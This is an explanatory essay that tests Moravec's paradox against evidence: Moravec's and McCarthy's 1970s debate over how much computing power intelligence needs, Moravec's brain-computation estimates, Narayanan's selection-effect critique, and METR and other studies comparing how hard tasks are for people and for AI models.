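# Moravec's paradox and whether machine intelligence has turned out to be computationally cheap

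## What Moravec claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines match human reasoning more easily than human perception and movement. Its best-known wording is from *Mind Children* (1988), in which Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This seems paradoxical because people ordinarily consider mastering chess a greater feat than picking a spoon up off the floor, which an infant can do.

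Moravec attributed this to evolution. Large parts of the human brain serve the senses and muscles, and he thought they store a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. He considered abstract thought a recent ability, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which seems harder than it is because people have not yet mastered it.

### Slow robots

Moravec's idea came out of his laboratory work on robots. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform that carried a television camera and was steered remotely by a large computer. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how it navigated. At each stop, the camera slid along a track about 50 centimetres long and took nine pictures. A program picked out some 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture, searched for them in the other eight, and calculated the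 distance to each from how much it shifted between pictures, since near things shift more than distant ones. The program then planned a path around everything it had located, moved the Cart forward about a metre, and started again. Each metre took ten to fifteen minutes, and a 20-metre obstacle course took about five hours. Some runs failed.

Other programs of the period did well at things people find difficult. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, listed chess programs that played like good amateurs and an MIT system that did algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people with experience of them. He wrote that results were most disappointing in the tasks people do "most naturally", such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning. His work on vision had convinced him that slow hardware was a major cause. He estimated that the computers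 were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it is specially wired to do.

Moravec first used evolution to argue for building mobile robots. In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, Moravec (1980) pointed out that good eyes and large brains had evolved separately in mammals, in birds, and in octopuses and squid, all of which move about. He took this as a sign that mobile robots lay on a direct route to machine intelligence.

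Moravec had the whole argument in place by September 1984, when he set it out in *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984). An average computer could add numbers more than a million times faster than a person. Expert systems, programs that reason within one narrow speciality, ran at about human speed. A computer of the same kind needed five hours to drive the Cart across a room. Moravec explained the differences by the age of the skills. Natural selection had been working on the senses and muscles for a billion years and on common sense for perhaps a million, while really deep thinking was "little more than a parlor trick" that human culture had developed over a few thousand years. People perform the recent skills inefficiently, so an efficient program can overtake them on modest hardware. The old skills use large, well-organised parts of the nervous system, and the computers of 1984 were too weak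 to compete.

Moravec acknowledged that he had seen the pattern before he could explain it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that "in hindsight" reasoning seemed much easier than perceiving and acting, and that this was "not hard to rationalize" in evolutionary terms. His evidence was a small set of programs and robots that he knew well. Carnegie Mellon had by then produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the hundred best chess players in the world, but a person had to type in the moves, and the best robot available for handling the pieces was complex and unreliable. The evidence on reasoning was also weaker than the phrase about adult performance suggests. In a 2003 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Moravec conceded that the first reasoning and game-playing programs had matched only human beginners, each at a single narrow task.

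### Other versions, and a looser one

Several people reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, had tried with colleagues to build a robot that could stack children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he reported that everyday problems had proved much more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard, and concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Rodney Brooks, another MIT roboticist, complained in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and had ignored what a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair. In the 1980s Brooks had responded by building robots that sensed and acted but did no reasoning. In *The Language Instinct* (1994),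 the psychologist Steven Pinker drew one main lesson from three and a half decades of work on AI: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

Pinker's line is closer than Moravec's to what people now mean by the paradox, and it is much broader. Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement, while the popular version compares everything people find hard with everything they find easy. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues against the popular version in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. One of his counterexamples is predicting share prices, which is hard for people and, as far as anyone knows, hard for machines. This contradicts the claim that hard problems are easy for machines, but it has no bearing on whether a checkers program is simpler to build than a robot with a toddler's perception and movement.

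Common sense makes the boundary harder to draw. The 1988 sentence mentions only perception and mobility, but Moravec listed common sense among the difficult things in 1976 and again in 1991, when he wrote that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Much of what people call reasoning, including most legal and medical reasoning, depends on such knowledge. So a machine that reasons badly about the everyday world is a counterexample to the paradox as stated in the 1988 sentence but confirms it as described in Moravec's other papers.

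### Three claims that can come apart

Moravec's paradox combines three claims. The *ordering claim* is that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec's own sentence gives one instance of it. The *computing claim* is that reasoning needs little computation while perception and movement need a great deal. The *evolutionary explanation* is that the oldest skills, including sensorimotor skill (the ability to perceive one's surroundings and move the body in response), are hard to reproduce because natural selection has refined them for longest.

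Moravec held all three claims, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a machine passes law examinations years before any robot can fold a shirt, but needs a building full of processors to pass them. The ordering claim would hold for that pair of tasks, but the computing claim would be in doubt, because the reasoning took so much computation.

Object recognition shows how the computing claim can hold while the ordering claim fails. Recognising a cup in a photograph takes far more arithmetic than adding up a column of figures, as the computing claim predicts. But machine performance at the task improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, after researchers began to run neural networks, a kind of program that learns from examples, on graphics chips, which do a great many calculations at once. According to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the scientific ideas dated largely from the 1980s, before *Mind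 Children* came out. Machines now did well at something toddlers do easily. The task still took a lot of computation, but that much computation had become practical.

Minsky is the best test case for the evolutionary explanation because he accepted the ordering but explained it differently. In *Uncommon Sense*, also from *The Society of Mind*, he asked why programmers had automated adult skills before childhood ones. A 1956 logic program and a 1961 calculus program each contained at most a hundred or so facts, most of them similar. A child building a house of blocks has to know about shape, colour, space, time, support and balance, and each kind of knowledge has to be represented in its own way. Minsky attributed the difficulty to this variety. If he was right, the ordering claim holds, but the age of a skill has nothing to do with it.

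### Terms for measuring computation

Moravec usually measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Researchers now more often count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. Comparisons between Moravec's figures and current ones are rough because some instructions do no arithmetic and a single instruction on a modern chip can perform many operations at once.

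Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a small further transformation and passes the result to the next layer. The weights, along with a few similar numbers, are the network's *parameters*. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has about a million parameters, and using it once takes about two million FLOP, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition.

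During training, a program gives the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this a vast number of times with further examples. *Training compute* is the total computation used, once, to produce a model. *Running compute*, which engineers also call inference, is the computation needed each time somebody uses the finished model. A model can need an enormous amount of training compute but little running compute.

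Moravec's comparisons between computers and nervous systems concerned running compute. He asked how fast a machine must be to do in real time what an eye or a brain does, which leaves out the computation needed to produce the eye or brain in the first place. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026), a list of interview questions drawn up with the help of AI models, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks whether training or running is the better analogy to animal intelligence. Gwern also asks whether AI systems that write code and pass examinations, while robots struggle with ordinary physical tasks, fit the paradox or violate what Moravec expected. In the spring of 2026, Gwern described Moravec as publicly silent for almost two decades.

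Those code-writing systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. To write, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again to produce the next, so a longer answer takes more running compute. If the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, every token of that working adds to the compute.

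The last term is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The system tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to a reward more likely. Moravec sketched something close to it in 1991 for a household robot cooking beef Stroganoff. At each step the robot's program would hold several alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, each with a numerical weight. A "pain" signal after a collision would lower the weights of recent choices, and a "pleasure" signal after a task done well would raise them. A robot that kept banging its elbow on a cabinet would gradually switch to the other hand. Developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models, for instance by rewarding a model whenever a program confirms that its answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

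### What a forecaster could do with it

Forecasters have few general rules about which tasks will prove easy for AI, so the ordering claim would be unusually convenient if it were true. As Narayanan points out, anyone could then predict what AI will do next just by asking how hard a task is for people. AI would automate scientific research before laundry, and policymakers could plan for the loss of office jobs first and leave manual work for later.

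The computing claim supports a different kind of forecast, the kind Moravec himself made. In *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that the first general-purpose robots would need about a billion operations per second, and he projected the growth of computer power to date their arrival to between 2000 and 2010. A forecaster who relies on human difficulty will expect clothes-folding to be among the last tasks automated for as long as people find it easy, while one who relies on computation will expect it once the necessary hardware is cheap enough, whether or not the work of scientists and lawyers has been automated by then.

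## Are tasks that are hard for people easy for machines?

Anyone forecasting from the ordering claim has to say how hard a task is for people, and "hard" has at least four meanings. People may take a long time to do the task, make many mistakes, need years of training, or, in most cases, be unable to do it at all.

These measures rank the same tasks differently. Of three example tasks, copying out a long novel takes the most time, because it takes weeks, and reading a chest X-ray takes the most training. Predicting whether a company's stock will rise or fall tomorrow takes a second, but it has the highest error rate and the fewest people who can do it, since hardly anybody does it reliably. A computer copies the novel in an instant and predicts stocks badly, so the ordering claim looks right if "hard" means slow and wrong if it means error-prone.

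Training is the hardest of the four to assess. An adult reads a street sign at a glance, but only after years of childhood lessons, and Moravec's one-year-old has been practising sight and movement for its whole waking life. Time depends heavily on who does the task. When METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, timed people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

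### Narayanan's four boxes

The obvious way to test the ordering claim is to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plot one against the other. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan says that nobody has done this, and argues that the tasks AI researchers have in mind are a badly skewed sample.

He sorts tasks into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines. Some are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers solve thousands of these every day, and they attract little attention. Others are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts, or building a Dyson sphere (a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star). Researchers make almost no progress on these, so they rarely discuss them. Researchers like to work on tasks such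 as football, which people can do and machines so far cannot, because people prove that the skill is possible. They also work on tasks such as searching the web, which machines do far better than people, because the results are so useful.

If researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, they will see a strong opposition between human and machine difficulty even if none exists. This is a selection effect, a pattern created by the choice of tasks.

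Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of hard or easy for people and hard or easy for machines. Each task scores +1 if people find it hard and −1 if they find it easy, and gets a second score for machines in the same way. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between them is the average product of the two scores. That product is +1 for the 200 tasks on which people and machines agree and −1 for the other 200. The correlation is therefore (200 − 200) / 400 = 0, so knowing how hard one of these tasks is for people does not help predict how hard it is for machines.

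If researchers notice all 200 mixed tasks but only 10 from each of the other two boxes, the correlation among the 220 tasks they notice is (20 − 200) / 220, or about −0.82. That would count as a very strong relationship in almost any science. Even if they noticed half of the tasks in those two boxes, the correlation would be (100 − 200) / 300, or about −0.33.

The hundred tasks in each box are invented, so this calculation shows only that selection could have produced the popular version of the paradox, not that it did. Nobody knows the real numbers, and there may not be any, because the total depends on what counts as one task. Noughts and crosses could be one task or thousands, one for each position on the board. Adding enough trivial sums to the list would make human and machine difficulty go together, so the correlation across all tasks may have no definite value.

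Selection also can't explain why some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. The calculus program and the Cart's five-hour runs in the 1970s were real results, no matter how many dull tasks observers left out. The selection argument is therefore strong against the general rule that what is hard for people is easy for machines, but much weaker against Moravec's narrower comparison of reasoning with perception and movement.

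### Do the examples belong in their boxes?

Some of Narayanan's own examples change boxes depending on how difficulty for people is measured. Football counts as easy because nearly any child can play it badly, but playing it well takes years of training and most people never manage it. Web search counts as hard because searching a large collection of pages by hand is extremely slow, but anyone who can read can do it. If both are measured by the training people need, football becomes hard for people and machines, and web search becomes easy for both. That supports Narayanan's argument, since both tasks end up in the boxes he thinks researchers neglect.

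The tasks that are hard for both people and machines are hard mostly because information or resources are lacking. An undeciphered script counts as hard for both by definition, but only until somebody reads it, with or without a computer. Stock prices and hit songs depend on what millions of people will do later, and much of the information needed to predict them doesn't exist yet. A Dyson sphere would be hard to build mainly because of the amount of material that somebody would have to move into space. These tasks are good counterexamples to the rule that what is hard for people is easy for machines, but they are poor evidence about which mental skills are hard for machines.

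Narayanan's strongest-sounding example is NP-complete problems. A proposed answer to one of these problems is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly in every case, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. A standard example is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list by a route shorter than a given length. Narayanan writes that there are strong mathematical reasons to think such problems "will forever be hard for AI."

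Those reasons rest on a widely believed but unproved conjecture, and they concern exact answers in the worst cases. Many typical cases are much easier, and programs routinely find good routes through large numbers of cities. Narayanan says that researchers work on approximate versions instead. There is also no reason to think that people have a fast general method that computers lack. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, but an ordinary program solves a newspaper puzzle in a fraction of a second. At the sizes people can attempt, many NP-complete problems are hard for people and easy for machines, which is one of the combinations Narayanan says researchers concentrate on.

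### Do models work longest on the problems that people do?

Nobody can sample all tasks, so researchers have tested smaller sets. In a study published in the journal PNAS in November 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared people with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reward to write out their working before they answer. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that people and models received the same seven kinds of problems, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with coloured grids. The researchers timed the people to the millisecond. For the models they counted the tokens of working, because the time a model takes depends mostly on the hardware.

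Models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation averaged 0.57 within a single kind of problem and reached 0.97 across kinds, though the second figure compares only seven averages. A correlation of 0.57 means that human time and token use share about a third of their variation (0.57 squared is 0.32). *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the kind of problem.

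These correlations are all positive. They would be negative if tasks that are hard for people were generally easy for machines. But the study could not compare reasoning with seeing or moving, because every problem was a short puzzle and nearly all of them tested reasoning.

Question length might explain the match in thinking effort between people and models, because longer questions take longer to read and may also draw longer answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this on questions that involve choosing the likelier of two explanations. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with the time people took. After statistically controlling for length, the match between people and GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, remained highly significant.

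Vankov and colleagues raised a more serious objection, which Hu and Wang summarise. They suspected that the token counts reflected wordiness learned in training and had little to do with difficulty. They found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's setting for reasoning effort had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long workings for sums like 2 + 2.

Hu and Wang then ran two sizes of the same model at three effort settings on six of the original seven kinds of problem. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across problems, and hardly moved when the setting changed. This stability is limited support, because the setting also hardly changed the length of the working, especially in arithmetic. Comparing pairs of sums gave better evidence. People take longer over a sum with three numbers than with two, or with a carry than without one, and in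 47 of 48 such comparisons the models also wrote more for the harder version. Carrying slows people down noticeably when a sum is in digits but not when it is in words, and the larger model showed the same difference, which a general tendency to write more would not explain.

Counting tokens is also a problem when models fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data for three of the seven kinds of problem. On the grid puzzles, people who solved a given puzzle had usually spent longer on it than people who failed, whereas models wrote the longest workings on the attempts that failed. Some of the people who failed had clearly given up early. The quickest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, against 79 for the slowest quarter. Models that failed kept writing, and used more words like "wait" and "actually" as they went.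 The contrast was less clear on relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight mistakes.

People and models roughly agree on which puzzles need more work, but a long chain of reasoning may mean that a model is stuck. Agreement was poor on the grid puzzles, the most visual of the seven kinds, where Wang found rank correlations with human times of only 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models.

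### Human time and machine success

METR's studies measure more directly whether a machine succeeds. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 software and machine learning tasks, from picking out a shell script by its file name (three seconds for a person) to speeding up a program for testing trading strategies (eight hours). They hired skilled professionals and timed them on most of the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts, and estimated the time for the rest. Then they had each AI model try each task about eight times and scored the results automatically.

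From this they calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The calculation assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. With logarithms to base 2 and METR's typical β of about 0.6, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains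 that it is not how long a model can work unattended.

All of this depends on human time predicting machine success, which it did in METR's tasks. Human time accounted for 80 to 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate, a correlation of about −0.9. Tasks that took people longer were much harder for the models, the opposite of what the ordering claim predicts. The correlation is this strong partly because the longest tasks took about a hundred thousand times as long as the shortest. Over that range, almost any sensible measure of a task's size would predict success.

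Later work supports the overall finding but weakens it for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's larger set of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated how hard each task was from which models solved it and compared this with human completion time. The two matched well over the whole range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where a two-minute task was nearly as hard for the models as a half-hour one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

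The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. METR also counts only successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study. A task that most people fail but a few finish quickly therefore looks easy. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum writer, ErnestScribbler (2026), included the failures, so that difficulty reflected errors as well as time. The models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but their growth rate changed by less than 10%.

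Outside software, the time a task takes people is a much poorer guide to how hard it is for machines. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gave 41 language models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do at work. People with experience of each job judged that a manager would accept about 60% of the results without changes. Results for tasks that take people ten times as long were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted. With METR's typical slope, the same tenfold increase would cut a 60% success rate to about 17%.

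In roughly half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no significant relationship between task length and success. Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with METR. The workers estimated how long tasks take instead of being timed, and errors in those estimates would flatten the slope. A worker reading a long report may also miss mistakes that an automatic test of a long program would catch. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to screen out tasks where a language model would save little time, which excluded many tasks that are hard for language models. Still, neither study found that machines do better on work that takes people longer.

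### Easy for people, hard for language models

Language models have done surprisingly badly on some tasks. Economists who study effort pay people to do small, tedious jobs. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether participants could secretly hand these jobs to an AI. They gave eight of the jobs to 23 language models, as pictures of the page a participant would see, with 20 attempts at each.

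| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a small grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Turn a seven-digit code into letters using a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a sequence of numbers | 90.0% |
| Copy out distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy nine special characters and spaces exactly | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
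| Complete a six-by-six sudoku | 25.0% |

Belotti and colleagues point out that the models were perfect at addition, which economists have traditionally considered demanding, and poor at counting zeros, which needs only careful looking. That fits the ordering claim well, but they did not give the tasks to people, so they have no human scores for comparison. Counting 150 digits without a slip is easy in that it needs no training, but it takes time. The sudoku doesn't fit the claim, because it is a reasoning puzzle that people find harder than counting, and the models did worst on it.

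The averages also combine very different scores from individual models. The best model counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and another solved 85% of the sudokus. The researchers limited every answer, including the working, to 2,048 tokens, which is little room for a sudoku. The newest models in the test dated from March 2026, so the averages don't show what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

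The study also shows that "easy for machines" depends on the machine. The tasks were hard for a language model looking at a picture, but a one-line program counts the zeros in a typed table perfectly, and a short one solves any six-by-six sudoku. Moravec could speak of machines in general because each program of his day did one thing, and he compared the best program for chess with the best program for steering a cart. By that standard, counting zeros has been easy for machines since the first computers.

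The grid puzzles in the MIT study come from a family of tests called ARC. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Of the seven kinds of problem in the study, these took both people and models the longest, even though they need no special training. This fits poorly with the common view that ARC is easy for humans and hard for AI, although one older model without a reasoning stage, DeepSeek-V3, did solve only 18 of 400 puzzles in Wang's data.

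Tests like these also have a selection effect. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists ARC-AGI and two other sets of visual puzzles as candidates for study, and warns that the designers of some such puzzles set out to make them harder for AI than for people. Other test-makers have tried ordinary questions on the best models of the day and kept the ones the models got wrong. A test built this way shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Its scores also date quickly, because developers soon have better models than the ones it was designed to defeat.

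### Where human difficulty is a useful guide

Human time predicts machine success well for programming but badly elsewhere. One explanation, which METR discusses, is that a long programming task has many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Tasks with more steps also take people longer, so machine failure rises with human time.

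The connection between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed at it should disappear when longer tasks don't require more steps, and for questions about videos it nearly does. METR found that the model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for videos at least fifteen times as long. A question about an hour of film may still concern only two or three moments in it. Video length is an imperfect measure of the time a person would need, though, since a person can skip through a video. METR also used price to measure the difficulty of paid freelance programming jobs, and found that the model o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive jobs.

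The same reasoning explains why a comparison within one kind of work doesn't carry over to another. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time, slightly worse than the 99% model does on a hundred steps. METR found such gaps between real kinds of work. In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of roughly one to three hours in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. For operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A task that took a person a couple of minutes of clicking was about as hard for a model as a programming problem that took a person an hour or more. On one computer-use test, the designers traced 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are a matter of seeing and pointing. Computer use was about two years behind the other skills and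 improving about as fast.

So the ordering claim is backwards within programming and most kinds of short reasoning puzzle, where problems that are harder for people are also harder for models. In much office work, and in questions about videos, the time a task takes people is a weak guide to how hard it is for models, or no guide at all. Across different kinds of work, human time can mislead in either direction. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks in spatial reasoning or everyday physics take people a moment and defeat AI systems, while other tasks take people an extremely long time and AI systems hardly any.

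Moravec would have expected the gap between seeing and reasoning, but a newer gap has appeared within reasoning. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's results for November 2026, by which time METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some skills were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. People find both programming and designing good tests hard, so human difficulty alone gave no reason to expect models to do so much better at programming.

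## How much computing power thinking was expected to need

Moravec used the price of computers to predict when machines would become intelligent, a method that only works if somebody knows how much computation intelligence takes. In the 1970s he disagreed about this with his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who led the AI laboratory at Stanford. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough but nobody yet understood how to program them to be intelligent, while Moravec thought they were about a million times too slow.

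According to Moravec's *Mind Children*, cited in Open Philanthropy (2016), McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. When no such machine appeared, McCarthy mostly blamed a shortage of ideas. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* reports that McCarthy said in 1978 that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money.

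### A millionfold shortfall

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (May 1976), Moravec made two comparisons between the human nervous system and the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, which ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

Moravec based one estimate on eyesight. He assumed that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point so that edges stand out. He got that figure by comparing the thickness of the visual part of the brain with the depth of nerve cells that one operation takes up. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points, and allowed ten images a second. That comes to 10,000 operations on a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made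 it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then cut this to about 100,000 times, because a program could skip some operations on some parts of the picture.

Moravec's other comparison used information theory. He assumed 40 billion nerve cells, each able to switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, which gives up to 40 trillion bits (yes-or-no choices) per second. A PDP-10 computer could choose among 32 instructions, 16 registers and 262,144 memory locations every millionth of a second. Each such choice carries 27 bits, so the computer's limit was 27 million bits per second. The nervous system was again ahead by a factor of about a million.

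The two estimates agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each depends on guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Moravec knew the figures were rough. His main argument was that AI researchers were wasting years looking for methods that needed little computation, when faster machines would let them try crude methods and improve them by experiment. He compared this to the history of flight, where engineers refined their wings after they had engines strong enough to get off the ground. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. He also accused influential people in the field of snobbery for wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics.

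Moravec expected the shortfall in computing power to disappear quickly. In 1976, about $1,000 bought a small processor and memory somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He predicted that the price of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years. At that rate, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986.

### McCarthy's answer

McCarthy replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought "present computers well enough programmed" could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision. He allowed that the shortest path might still include Moravec's millionfold increase, but he rejected as "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to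 most AI problems were already known.

His best argument was arithmetic. If a thousand operations were enough to see a picture, and each took 160 seconds, then a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. A newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. He had no program that could do this, so speed could not have been all that was missing.

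Modern figures support McCarthy on this point but also show why he underestimated the problem. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) reports that ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, needs about 10 billion FLOP per picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. At one operation per instruction, a PDP-10 with enough memory would have processed a picture in under three hours, well within the time McCarthy allowed, but would have needed some 300,000 years to train the network. So a computer of 1976 was nearly fast enough to run a program that recognises objects, but far too slow to produce one by training a neural network. Moravec was right that faster machines would help people find the programs.

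### The retina calculation

Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) describes a "long stall" in the computing power available to AI researchers from 1960 to 1990, because the money available for each computer fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout.

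During the stall, Moravec looked for a firmer estimate and based it on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understood the retina better than almost any other part of the nervous system, and his robots needed programs that did a similar job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation in its final form.

Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina on a single image takes 100 million instructions. At ten images a second, that is a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000:

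1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. It assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how he arrived at this figure. The table combines that account with the forecasts he published in 1976 and 1998.

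| Period | Method | Operations per second for a whole brain | Expected price and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Comparing how often nerve cells and computer circuits switch | 1 trillion (10^12) | $1 million by 1986 |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of nerve cells | 10 trillion (10^13) | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion (10^14) | $1,000 in the 2020s |

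The estimate rose a hundredfold in about 25 years, while the expected date moved back by about 40 years. The last tenfold rise came from Moravec's decision to scale up from the retina by volume, because nerve cells in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and a large cell may do the work of several small ones. His estimate for the retina itself was still a billion operations per second.

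### Deep Blue as a check

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for a human brain. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using specialised chips that Moravec rated as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth.

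This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency and Moravec calculated it from the brain estimate he was trying to confirm. If Deep Blue had needed only 30,000 MIPS, the efficiency would have been one in 3,000, which sounds just as plausible for a brain that evolved to do other things. Moravec rated a person's ability to do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, an efficiency below one part in 100 trillion. Because the efficiency could fall anywhere in such a wide range, Deep Blue could have contradicted his estimate only by needing more than 100 million MIPS.

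The comparison also assumes that playing chess at Kasparov's level takes as much computation as Deep Blue used. McCarthy drew the opposite lesson from Deep Blue in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), arguing that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to equal a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. He predicted that a better understanding of human chess would lead to programs that did far less computation.

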